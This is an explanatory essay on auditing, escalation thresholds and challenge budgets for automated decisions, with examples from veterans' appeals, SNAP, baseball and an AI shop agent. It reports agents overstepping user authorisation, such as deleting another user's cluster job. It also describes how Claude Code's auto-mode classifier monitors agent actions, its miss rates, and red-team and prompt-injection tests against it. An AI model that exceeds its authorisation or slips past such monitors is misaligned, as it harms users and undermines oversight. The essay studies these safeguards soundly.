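People inside an organisation may respond to consequences other than fines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of research at AI companies and question the staff responsible for them. The staff would have to explain the work without AI help, however much of it an AI had done. If they couldn't, they would have to pause the work until they could, and a team that failed repeatedly would have to withdraw affected releases.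 Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful, citing experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

A few random audits can expose a widespread failing. If staff couldn't explain a quarter of their work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one piece of work they couldn't explain, since 1 − 0.75¹⁷ is about 0.99. Rare faults are much harder to find. A fault that affects 10 of the shop's 10,000 decisions has only a 40% chance of appearing among 500 random reviews, and the reviewer still has to notice it.

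### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The main test of random review in mass adjudication involved human decisions at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' disputes over benefits, mostly for disability. A veteran who loses there can go to a separate court, which may reverse the decision or send it back for further work (a remand). In 1998, the Board set up a quality review programme to measure its accuracy and reduce remands. The programme randomly selected at least 5% of judges' draft decisions, and a team of elite staff attorneys checked them. When the attorneys found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before it was issued.

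The team reviewed drafts picked by lottery, so reviewed and unreviewed cases should have differed only by chance. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared them using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had "no appreciable effects on appeals or remands", and the estimates were precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office.

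Their explanation is that the programme's two aims conflicted. The Board used the reviews to calculate the accuracy rate of 91% to 95% that it reported to Congress and the public. Every error that the attorneys recorded lowered this rate, and they applied a very forgiving standard. Ho and Marcus, two of the researchers, write in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the attorneys identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate in the same decisions. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free. Veterans with good grounds are more likely to appeal, which makes that figure weaker evidence against the attorneys' reviews. The one-sixth figure doesn't have this weakness, because it compares findings on the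 same decisions.

The study shows that the reviews didn't improve the decisions reviewed, but it can't show whether the risk of review made judges more careful. Any judge's drafts could be drawn, so greater care would have improved reviewed and unreviewed drafts alike. Still, the judges seem to have had little reason to fear a memo. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that an agency's own quality management needs to be combined with outside intervention and oversight.

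The Board kept a random review, but *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that its consequences were still weak. In the 2022 fiscal year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 randomly drawn drafts (8.1%) in the newer of the Board's two appeal systems. From this, GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions had errors. But reviewers counted only errors that the Board considered "undebatable", judges could ignore the feedback, and nobody tracked whether they corrected the drafts. Meanwhile, the court sent back at least part of over 80% of the cases appealed to it, which Board officials blamed partly on the court's loose standard for an adequate explanation. In June 2024, Board officials told GAO that judges now had to say in writing whether they accepted the feedback.

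### Random review of food benefits

State agencies decide who gets benefits from SNAP, the main US food benefits programme, and how much they get. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how each state audits a random sample of recipient households every month. State auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again, and gather new information to work out the correct payment. In the 2024 fiscal year, they counted a payment as an error if it differed from the correct amount by more than $56. The payment error rate is the total of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits, so it includes overpayments, which recipients are unlikely to appeal.

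USDA (2026), the agriculture department, put the national error rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62%, equal to $10.1 billion in wrong payments. The rate was 10.93% the year before, and USDA (2025) noted that it was "not a measure of program fraud". States with a rate of 6% or more must submit a plan to fix the causes of their errors. Under a 2025 law, they will also have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their residents' benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027. Until now, the federal government has paid the full cost of benefits. A state with a rate of 6% or more that pays out $1 billion a year in benefits would owe at least $50 million.

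It is too early to say whether the charges will reduce errors. APHSA, which represents state human services agencies, points out that the 2025 results mainly reflect how states worked before the law passed (APHSA 2026). A Senate committee's farm bill may also delay the charges, according to an October 2026 congressional research report that Chohlas-Wood cites.

Chohlas-Wood reports that states have already responded by training staff, giving applicants clearer instructions and modernising their computer systems, but that some have also considered restricting eligibility or leaving SNAP altogether. The audit may encourage restriction because the payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits, so a family that a state wrongly turns away doesn't count against it. Auditing only the refunds a shop paid would likewise reward the shop for refusing anyone with a complicated story,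 so a random draw has to include refusals.

Sharp thresholds are also a problem, because so much money can depend on which cases happen to be sampled. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* (2026) reports a rate of 5.9%, just under the threshold. If the rate were a simple share of cases, a state would need a sample of more than 200,000 to measure it to within a tenth of a point. Less money would depend on chance if the charge rose gradually with the error rate.

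### What an audit can do for one customer

One objection to random audits is that they give most wronged people no remedy. An audit can produce a good estimate of the error rate, but that estimate doesn't restore a customer's lost account.

Supporters reply that an audit can reopen a whole class of cases. Suppose the shop's rule on missing parcels caused 60 of the month's 400 errors. A random sample of 500 would include about three of them, with a 95% chance of including at least one. Once reviewers see how the rule causes errors, the shop can search its records for other accounts closed under it, as it could after a collective complaint. SNAP's auditors record which part of each case was wrong and how the error arose, which would help with such a search. The listed causes include computer programming errors and faulty automatic updates to many cases at once.

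Random review works only if the reviewers can tell when a decision was wrong. The order history misled the agent about the kettle, and it would probably mislead a reviewer who read nothing else. The shop's auditors would have to talk to the customer, as SNAP's do. If that doubled the time per case to half an hour, the shop could review only 250 cases, and its margin of error would widen from 1.7 to 2.4 points. I think the wider margin would be worth accepting, because a more precise estimate isn't much use if the reviewers miss errors like the one about the kettle.

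Some errors are isolated, so there is no group of similar decisions to reopen. If the agent refused a refund because it misread one oddly worded message, searching the records will not find others like it. Unless the random draw picks that case, the customer will have to ask for a review.

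## The case for letting the system escalate doubtful or high-stakes decisions

When the shop's agent misreads an oddly worded message, it may also have some indication that its reading could be wrong. If so, the shop could make it pass the case to a person before it refuses the refund. An escalation threshold like this can trigger review without a complaint from the customer, who may not even know that an agent made the decision, and without a lottery picking the case.

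Supporters of thresholds point out that the system can check all 10,000 decisions as it makes them. It can hold a doubtful account closure or payment until someone reviews it. Reviewers then spend their time on decisions where a mistake is likely or would be serious.

### When a review is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for when to escalate. Let c_l be the cost of a review, c_w the cost of a wrong decision, and *p* the probability that the agent's decision is right. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_w. If it escalates, the cost is c_l. Escalating is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − *p*) × c_w, which means when

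*p* < 1 − c_l / c_w

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the agent should escalate when it is less than 95% likely to be right. At 97%, the expected loss from acting is $3, which is less than the cost of a review, so the agent should act. At 90%, the expected loss is $10, so it should escalate.

The shop pays $7.50 for a review, and a wrong refusal costs the customer $80, so the agent should escalate a refusal when it is less than about 91% sure. If wrongly closing an account does $500 of damage, the agent should escalate a closure when it is less than 98.5% sure. An agent that is 96% sure of both decisions should refuse the refund without review but escalate the closure. It should never escalate a decision about a $5 voucher, because the review costs more than the error.

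This rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption, though its agent escalates to a stronger AI model, not a person. If the reviewer is right with probability *q*, the threshold for a finished decision falls to *q* − c_l / c_w. With c_l = $5, c_w = $100 and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 0.85 instead of 0.95. If the agent is more likely to be right than the reviewer, even a free review makes errors more likely.

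The rule also assumes that staff can review every decision that falls below the threshold. If 2,000 decisions fall below it and staff can review only 500, the shop should rank them by expected loss and review the top 500. A $1,000 refund that is 98% likely to be right has an expected loss of $20, so it comes ahead of an $80 refund that is 90% likely to be right, which has an expected loss of $8.

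### Thresholds on stakes

A deployer can also set a threshold on stakes alone, so that every payment above $500, every deletion of customer records and every message to an outsider goes to a person. The system can read the sum, the command or the recipient from the action, so it doesn't need to estimate *p*.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has some rules of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, none of the agent's settings automatically lets it delete certain critical folders or use a tool that the user has marked as needing approval. But users who have chosen to skip permission checks can switch off the prompt for dangerous deletions.

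When an error is expensive enough, the formula gives almost the same result as a stakes threshold. With a $5 review and a $10,000 error, the agent should escalate unless it is at least 99.95% likely to be right. To confirm with 95% confidence that its error rate is 0.05% or lower, the shop would have to check about 6,000 such decisions and find no errors, so it is simpler to send every $10,000 payment to a person.

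But stakes thresholds send reviewers many decisions that are obviously right. In the earlier example of stratified sampling, the shop made 1,000 high-stakes decisions in a month, twice as many as its staff could review. It could raise the threshold, or send reviewers only the high-stakes decisions the system is least sure about.

Some high-stakes actions also look minor. A fraudster can claim ten refunds of $90 to stay under a $100 limit, so the limit should apply to a customer's total over some period. A limit on sums also won't catch an email that gives a customer's address to a stranger, and nobody can take that email back. The shop therefore needs to list some types of action to escalate as well as set limits on sums.

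### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It used to ask the user to approve most of these actions, and users approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In auto mode, announced in March 2026, a second AI model decides instead whether an action can go ahead.

Many actions never reach that second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Claude Code can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, since programmers normally keep earlier versions and can reverse the edits. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

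The system first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it looks at the action again and reasons through it, which clears most false alarms. More than twenty default rules define what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data to outsiders, switching off logs, and interfering with other people's work.

The classifier also has to assess whether the user authorised the action. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the job could have been someone else's. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read, to keep the agent's arguments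 from leading to a bad decision.

When an action is blocked, the agent first receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and returns to the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the run.

This works well in programming, where there is often another way to do the same task. It would work less well in the shop because, if a classifier blocked the agent from refusing the kettle refund, the agent might offer a $10 voucher instead, and the case would never reach the staff.

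In March, Anthropic reported how the classifier performed on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

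The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%.

The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee had refused or that were flagged afterwards. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those.

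In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks for a proposed code change to be cleaned up hasn't agreed to have the project's shared history overwritten. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix that did more good than harm. It advised users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave auto mode deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it allowed most of the unsafe actions, though they caution that their result isn't comparable with Anthropic's result on real use.

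### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By then, the company had given the classifier more information. It now checks whether the destination is public or private before the agent uploads code, and what would be erased before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. Auto mode is also designed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outsider. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

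Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real programming sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among these, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The 7% can't be compared with March's 17%, because Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, while the March actions came from an agent that was trying to help.

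Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. In another test, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude Code with instructions hidden in material it read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But even without auto mode, these attacks succeeded an average of only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so the test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds. The software developer Willison (2026) hoped that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

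On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Sessions without a user interface, and those configured for US health privacy rules, still started in manual mode.

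### Whether a system knows when it is likely to be wrong

A threshold on doubt is only as good as the system's estimate of *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested these estimates in eight language models from four families, using records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each model then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. In a side test, some models faced moral dilemmas about self-driving cars and escalated most of them.

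In the main runs, the prompt included a hint about accuracy, such as the lender's 91% approval rate for applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers used these hints to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below shows how serious an error would have to be, according to the formula, for that threshold to make sense.

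| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 times the cost of a review |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No cost is high enough |

A threshold over 100% means the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. A model's size didn't predict its threshold. If the shop replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and changed nothing else, its staff might see far fewer cases and could mistake this for an improvement in the agent.

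The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated, with an average self-estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its self-estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. A shop that checked only its agent's average confidence could likewise miss serious overconfidence about stolen parcels.

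If an agent overstates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points, a 95% threshold for acting alone is effectively an 85% threshold. The agent then acts alone on a decision that is 86% likely to be right, saving $5 on review but incurring an expected loss of $14. Shaikh proves that the extra cost of poor escalation decisions depends on how well calibrated the agent's estimate is, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a smarter rule for choosing which cases to escalate.

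DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to improve the models' choices. They measured how often a model chose correctly between acting and escalating when an error cost four times as much as a review. Qwen3.5-9B scored 62% at first. Telling it the costs raised its score only to 64%, and letting it reason at length didn't help by itself. Doing both raised the score to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with both.

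Training worked even better, as long as the model had the hint. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the model's accuracy from the hint and calculated the expected cost. It then made almost every choice correctly, even on film ratings, which weren't in its training. When they removed the hint, its score fell to about 84% across a range of cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an invented figure for its accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

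The study covers only yes-or-no predictions, and none of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026. Newer models may judge their own accuracy better. But in these tests, a larger model from the same family was sometimes better calibrated and sometimes worse, so deployers shouldn't assume an upgrade will help. Deployers should measure calibration on their own decisions, separately for each common type of case.

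### The 240 errors that nobody doubts

Suppose the shop's system flags the 500 decisions it is least certain about, and these contain 40% of the month's 400 errors. Reviewers find 160 errors, eight times as many as in a random sample of the same size and four times as many as in the example with challenges. The other 240 are confident errors, meaning wrong decisions about which the system was not especially uncertain.

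Leaving those 240 errors uncaught can be reasonable, because they are spread among 9,500 decisions, of which 97.5% are right. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, reviewing all 9,500 would cost $47,500 and prevent $24,000 of damage. The agent might even be perfectly calibrated, since an agent that is 97.5% sure should be wrong one time in forty.

For a threshold to be useful, the scores must differ between right and wrong decisions as well as being calibrated, which is possible only if something in the record differs too. An agent that gave every decision a 96% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated for this shop, but its scores wouldn't help to choose which 500 to review.

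The kettle refusal could easily be a confident error. The agent might be 99% sure that a third missing parcel in six months is abuse, because nothing in the order history distinguishes the customer from a fraudster. If confident errors come from a missing fact, they will keep affecting the people it applies to.

A second AI that grades the first may also miss these errors. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one model answered questions about financial reports and another scored the answers. Rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% error limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers. They also show that a stricter score threshold doesn't necessarily lower the error rate among released answers.

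Choosing the threshold based on human experts' grades of a set of pilot answers gave better results. As the experts graded more answers, the share that the system could release without review rose from 2.5% to about 24%, with an error rate of around 1.2%. Even at 24%, the shop's staff would have to handle about 7,600 decisions a month.

### Flags and risk scores in food benefits

A deployer can also escalate cases that resemble past errors, even if nothing in the file looks wrong. Chohlas-Wood compared this approach with AI flags in a simulation of SNAP, in which simulated reviewers checked human caseworkers' decisions before any money went out.

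In risk-based review, a statistical model trained on past audits ranks households by how likely their payment is to be wrong. Reviewers start at the top and search chosen parts of each file, such as income. In AI-flagged review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a payslip that doesn't match the income a caseworker entered. In the combined version, reviewers check flagged cases first, in order of risk, and then search unflagged cases.

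The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) that started with payment error rates of at least 6%, the threshold for the new charges on states. Risk-based review brought the rate below 6% in 25 of them, AI flags alone did so in 19, and the combination did so in 26. Where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

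AI flags alone missed the target in some places because certain errors leave no trace in the file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, there may be no document that contradicts the application. A risk score can still lead a reviewer to check that household because similar households have had errors before. In Massachusetts, the AI had flagged every error it could detect before the state reached the target. California reached it with AI flags, using about a tenth of the staff time that risk-based review needed.

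These results depend on assumptions about how well the AI would work, because no AI read any case files. Chohlas-Wood took errors that auditors had already found, assumed AI would flag 80% of the detectable ones, and added enough false flags to make one flag in five wrong. Checking a flag took five minutes and corrected a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a file took ten minutes and succeeded half the time. Much of the sevenfold difference in cost follows from these figures. When Chohlas-Wood changed which errors AI could detect, the number of jurisdictions that succeeded with flags alone ranged from 14 to 27. But the combination remained cheaper than risk scores alone in most jurisdictions under every set of assumptions tested.

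The shop could build a risk score from its own audits. If reviewers who talk to customers find that 30% of the agent's refusals are wrong when a customer reports a third missing parcel, the shop can escalate all such refusals, however confident the agent is. But the shop would have to discover this pattern first, and it may not appear in the cases where the agent already has low confidence.

### An error limit that doesn't rely on calibration

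*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. The deployer chooses α, the share of all errors that may escape review. Reviewers see every decision scored below a threshold and, to audit the threshold itself, a random fraction γ of the decisions above it.

The threshold moves whenever a reviewer finds an error. If the error was below the threshold, the case was already due for review, so the threshold falls slightly, by ηα, where η is a step size the deployer chooses. If a random check found the error above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ. This rise is much larger because each error found in a random check represents many that nobody checked.

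Suppose the shop wants at most 20% of errors to escape, checks 5% of confident decisions at random, and sets η to 0.01. Each error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.002, and each one found above raises it by 0.15. If the agent becomes overconfident, random checks will find more errors among its confident decisions, and the threshold will rise until reviewers see more of those errors.

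Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/*n*, where *n* is the expected number of errors. The proof makes no assumptions about the scores and holds even if the agent changes over time. For the shop, the gap is at most 120/*n*. That limit is 30 percentage points after a month with 400 errors, which is too loose to be much use, and 2.5 points after a year with 4,800.

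The guarantee limits missed errors but not the number of reviews. If the agent's scores don't help predict errors, the shop would have to review about 80% of decisions, or 8,000 a month, to catch 80% of errors. Even with good scores, checking 5% of 9,500 confident decisions takes about 475 reviews, nearly all that the shop can handle. It could check 1% instead, but the guarantee would then take longer to become useful.

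Gibbs and colleagues tested versions of the method on unsafe chatbot responses, notes on interview transcripts, and text and image labels. The share of missed errors was generally close to the target, though slightly above it for some versions on two datasets. Better scores reduced the number of reviews needed.

The method assumes that the reviewer is always right. A reviewer who reads only the order history would record the kettle refusal as correct, and the threshold wouldn't move. The method also counts all errors equally, whether a wrongly refused voucher or a wrongly closed account. The shop could run it separately for account closures, but with fewer errors in each group, the guarantee would take longer to tighten.

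### When the deployer sets the threshold

The shop pays for reviews, but its customers bear much of the loss from wrong refusals. Suppose the shop enters only its own losses into the formula. If its agent wrongly pays a fraudster, the shop loses $80, so with a $7.50 review the threshold is 0.91. If the agent wrongly refuses an honest customer, the shop keeps the $80 and perhaps loses $10 in future profit, so the threshold is 0.25. An agent that was 85% sure of its decision would therefore escalate a payment but refuse a refund without review. This can happen even if the agent is perfectly calibrated and the shop follows its own rule.

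Internal Meta documents show how a company's revenue can affect a threshold, though this one was for banning advertisers, not for sending cases to a reviewer. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a November 2025 investigation based on those documents. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It let likely scammers below that level keep advertising but charged them more. A company that weighed only the two mistakes would choose a 95% threshold if it thought banning an honest advertiser was 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one.

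A decent argument for a high threshold for banning advertisers is that a wrongful ban can badly hurt a small business. But according to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 also wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. A small advertiser could stay until it had at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes.

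Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view and that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. It said that the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in testing they reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue. Even if Meta's account is right, the people who lost money to the scams had no part in choosing the 95% threshold.

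A regulator could require deployers to count the customer's loss in c_w. The shop would then have to use a threshold of 0.91 for an $80 refusal, the same as for an $80 payment. But the shop also supplies the confidence scores, and if its agent reports 99% for almost every decision, the scores will rarely fall below the threshold. The regulator would therefore need records of the scores and a random sample of confident decisions, drawn by someone other than the shop, to check how often decisions scored at 99% are right.

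## The case for limiting how many challenges each party gets

A shop that sets its own escalation threshold can do so without counting its customers' losses. A challenge budget lets the customers who bear those losses choose which cases get reviewed, but limits each of them to a few. For example, every customer might get two challenges a year and lose one only when a reviewer upholds the agent's decision.

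Supporters of budgets argue that if challenges are free and unlimited, a customer gains by filing one however small its chance of success. The effort of writing a complaint used to deter most people, but an AI agent can write thousands. In the earlier example, chatbots raised the number of challenges to 1,080 a month, of which 120 were justified. The shop's staff can review only 500, so if they pick at random, they will reach about 56 of the 120.

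The problem would get worse if every customer had an AI assistant that automatically contested whatever the shop's agent decided. The shop would then receive 10,000 challenges, 400 of them justified, and its 500 reviews would correct about 20 errors, as many as a random audit would. A customer with a doorbell video of the theft would have no better chance of a review than a fraudster. Allowing only one challenge per decision wouldn't help, because all 10,000 would be first challenges. Honest customers couldn't fix the problem by holding back either, because they would only lose their own chance of a review.

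A limit makes the assistants save their challenges for the decisions most worth contesting. Their users also know things about the stakes that the shop doesn't. Two customers may each have lost $80, but one of them needed it for groceries. An escalation threshold treats the two refusals alike, whereas a customer with few challenges will use one on the refusal that does them the most harm. Rich customers also get no more challenges than poor ones, because the shop doesn't sell them.

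### When to use a challenge

Suppose that winning a challenge is worth *G* to its holder, and that losing costs the holder a challenge that would have been worth *V* later on. If *s* is the chance of success, challenging brings in *sG* on average and costs (1 − *s*)*V*. The holder should challenge when *sG* is greater than (1 − *s*)*V*, which means when

*s* > *V* / (*G* + *V*)

If a reversal is worth $100 and the challenge at risk is worth $50, the holder should challenge when the chance of success is above one third. That threshold falls to about 11% if the reversal is worth $400 and rises to about 83% if it is worth $10.

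The rule changes if successful challenges also count against the limit. Challenging is then worthwhile only when *sG* is greater than *V*, so the $100 decision needs more than a 50% chance of success. Worse, a customer certain to win back $40 would let the error stand to save a challenge worth $50. Returning successful challenges avoids this.

Fees, deposits and suspensions can also discourage weak challenges, and the same reasoning gives a threshold for each:

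| Limit on challenges | Cost of winning | Cost of losing | Challenge when *s* is above | With *G* = $100 and $50 at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, none given back | One challenge, worth *V* | One challenge, worth *V* | *V* / *G* | 50% |
| Fixed number, successes given back | Nothing | One challenge, worth *V* | *V* / (*G* + *V*) | 33% |
| Fee *F* | *F* | *F* | *F* / *G* | 50% |
| Deposit *D*, refunded after a success | Nothing | *D* | *D* / (*G* + *D*) | 33% |
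| Suspension, with probability *t* after a failure | Nothing | *tV* on average, where *V* is the value of being able to complain | *tV* / (*G* + *tV*) | 5% if *t* is 10% |

A refundable deposit works like a challenge that people get back if they win, except that they stake money. People who deal with a company only once have no use for a spare challenge, so the risk of losing it won't make them hesitate, but the risk of losing $50 will. The drawback is that losing $50 is much harder on some people than on others.

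### Two challenges per team

Major League Baseball introduced a challenge budget in 2026. Its cameras track every pitch, including those nobody challenges. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, a human umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box over home plate, and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. The batter can challenge a called strike, and the pitcher or catcher can challenge a called ball, but they must do so immediately. A machine then rechecks the pitch, and its ruling is final. This means a machine reviews a person, the reverse of the arrangement in the shop.

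Each team starts with two challenges, which its batters and fielders share, and keeps any challenge that succeeds. According to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, or 4.35 a game, and won 5,686 of them. Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49%, and pitchers, who rarely challenged, 40%.

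*Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule above to these decisions, measuring *G* and *V* in the runs a team can expect to score or prevent. It compares two called strikes from the first inning. Starling Marte took a third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base. Reversing the call would have gained 0.782 runs, and losing a challenge would have given up 0.090, so Marte needed only a 10.3% chance of success to justify a challenge. Marte let the call stand, although the tracking data put the pitch outside the zone. Nathaniel Lowe took a first strike with nobody on base and challenged it successfully, although a reversal was worth just 0.032 runs and Lowe therefore needed a 72.6% chance of success.

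The *ABS Metrics Documentation* on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, uses a simpler version that sets the value of a challenge at 0.2 runs throughout the game, so a player should be 40% sure before contesting a call worth 0.3 runs. In the model by Pipping-Gamón and colleagues, this value, *V*, depends on how much of the game is left and how many challenges the team has. A home batter in the first inning with nobody out and 0.10 runs at stake needs to be about 47% sure if the team has two challenges, and 61% sure if it has one. The fixed value of 0.2 runs would require 67% in both cases, which is too cautious if their model is right.

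Players do seem to take some account of *V*. In games up to mid-June, teams with both challenges left won 60% of their challenges in the first inning but only 36% in the ninth, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*. That makes sense, because an unused challenge is worth little when the game is nearly over, so long shots become worthwhile. However, in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found only modest differences between players whose team had one challenge left and those whose team had two, when they had similar evidence that the call was wrong.

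The baseball records also show why a high success rate doesn't prove that someone uses challenges well. Among catchers who challenged often, J.T. Realmuto had the best success rate, 81%. William Contreras won only 57% of his challenges, slightly below the average for catchers. But he made more challenges than any other catcher, so his prevented the most runs.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues found the same pattern across the league. They developed their policy on games from the first half of the season and tested it on 983 later games, assuming that players see pitches no more clearly than their past decisions suggest. Under the policy, teams would have made 6.14 challenges a game instead of 4.59. Their success rate would have fallen from 55% to 44%, but they would have recovered 18.5% more runs. They kept the recorded pitches fixed in this calculation, although reversing a call would have changed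 what happened next.

### The wrong calls that nobody challenged

In *ABS Data Dump*, Sheehan (2026) counted the wrong calls that players let stand even though their team had a challenge left. Through 10 May, the weekly figures total 2,407 calls for batters and 2,028 for pitchers and catchers, or about 7.3 a game. Over roughly the same period, challenges corrected about 2.2 calls a game. Players who were free to challenge therefore left more than three-quarters of the wrong calls alone. At 7.3 a game, the full season would have included about 17,700 of these unchallenged calls, compared with the 5,686 that players got reversed.

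Many of these calls were wrong by a fraction of an inch, but players also let clearer mistakes go. Lee and colleagues found that batters challenged about 19% to 30% of calls that were wrong by one to three inches, and fielders 31% to 65%, depending on the distance.

Players did better on the calls that mattered more. In the 983 test games, correcting every wrong call would have been worth 1.347 runs a game to the two teams combined. Players recovered 0.452 of those runs, or 34%, and even the best policy would have recovered only 0.536, or 40%. Errors remain because players are unsure where each pitch went and have a limited number of challenges to lose. A player who could see exactly where each pitch went could correct every error without losing a challenge, and so could a player with unlimited challenges, by challenging every call.

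Baseball Reference's figures show that in 35% of cases a team made at most one challenge in a game, so it must have had at least one left at the end. A limit can evidently discourage people who never reach it. Some of this caution may wear off with practice. In the playoffs, teams challenged more often than before and batters won a larger share, according to the Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

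### A higher reversal rate with fewer errors corrected

The shop could easily make the same mistake as someone who judges catchers by their success rate. In the original example, it received 40 justified challenges and 96 unjustified ones. If a budget cuts these to 32 and 48, the reversal rate rises from 29% to 40%. A manager might correctly report that the budget has improved the quality of challenges, but reviewers now correct 32 errors instead of 40.

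The shop avoids 56 reviews, which would have taken 14 hours and cost $420. The eight customers who no longer challenge lose at least $640 between them, and more if any of them also lost an account. The staff had plenty of time for all 136 challenges, so the shop would have done better without the budget.

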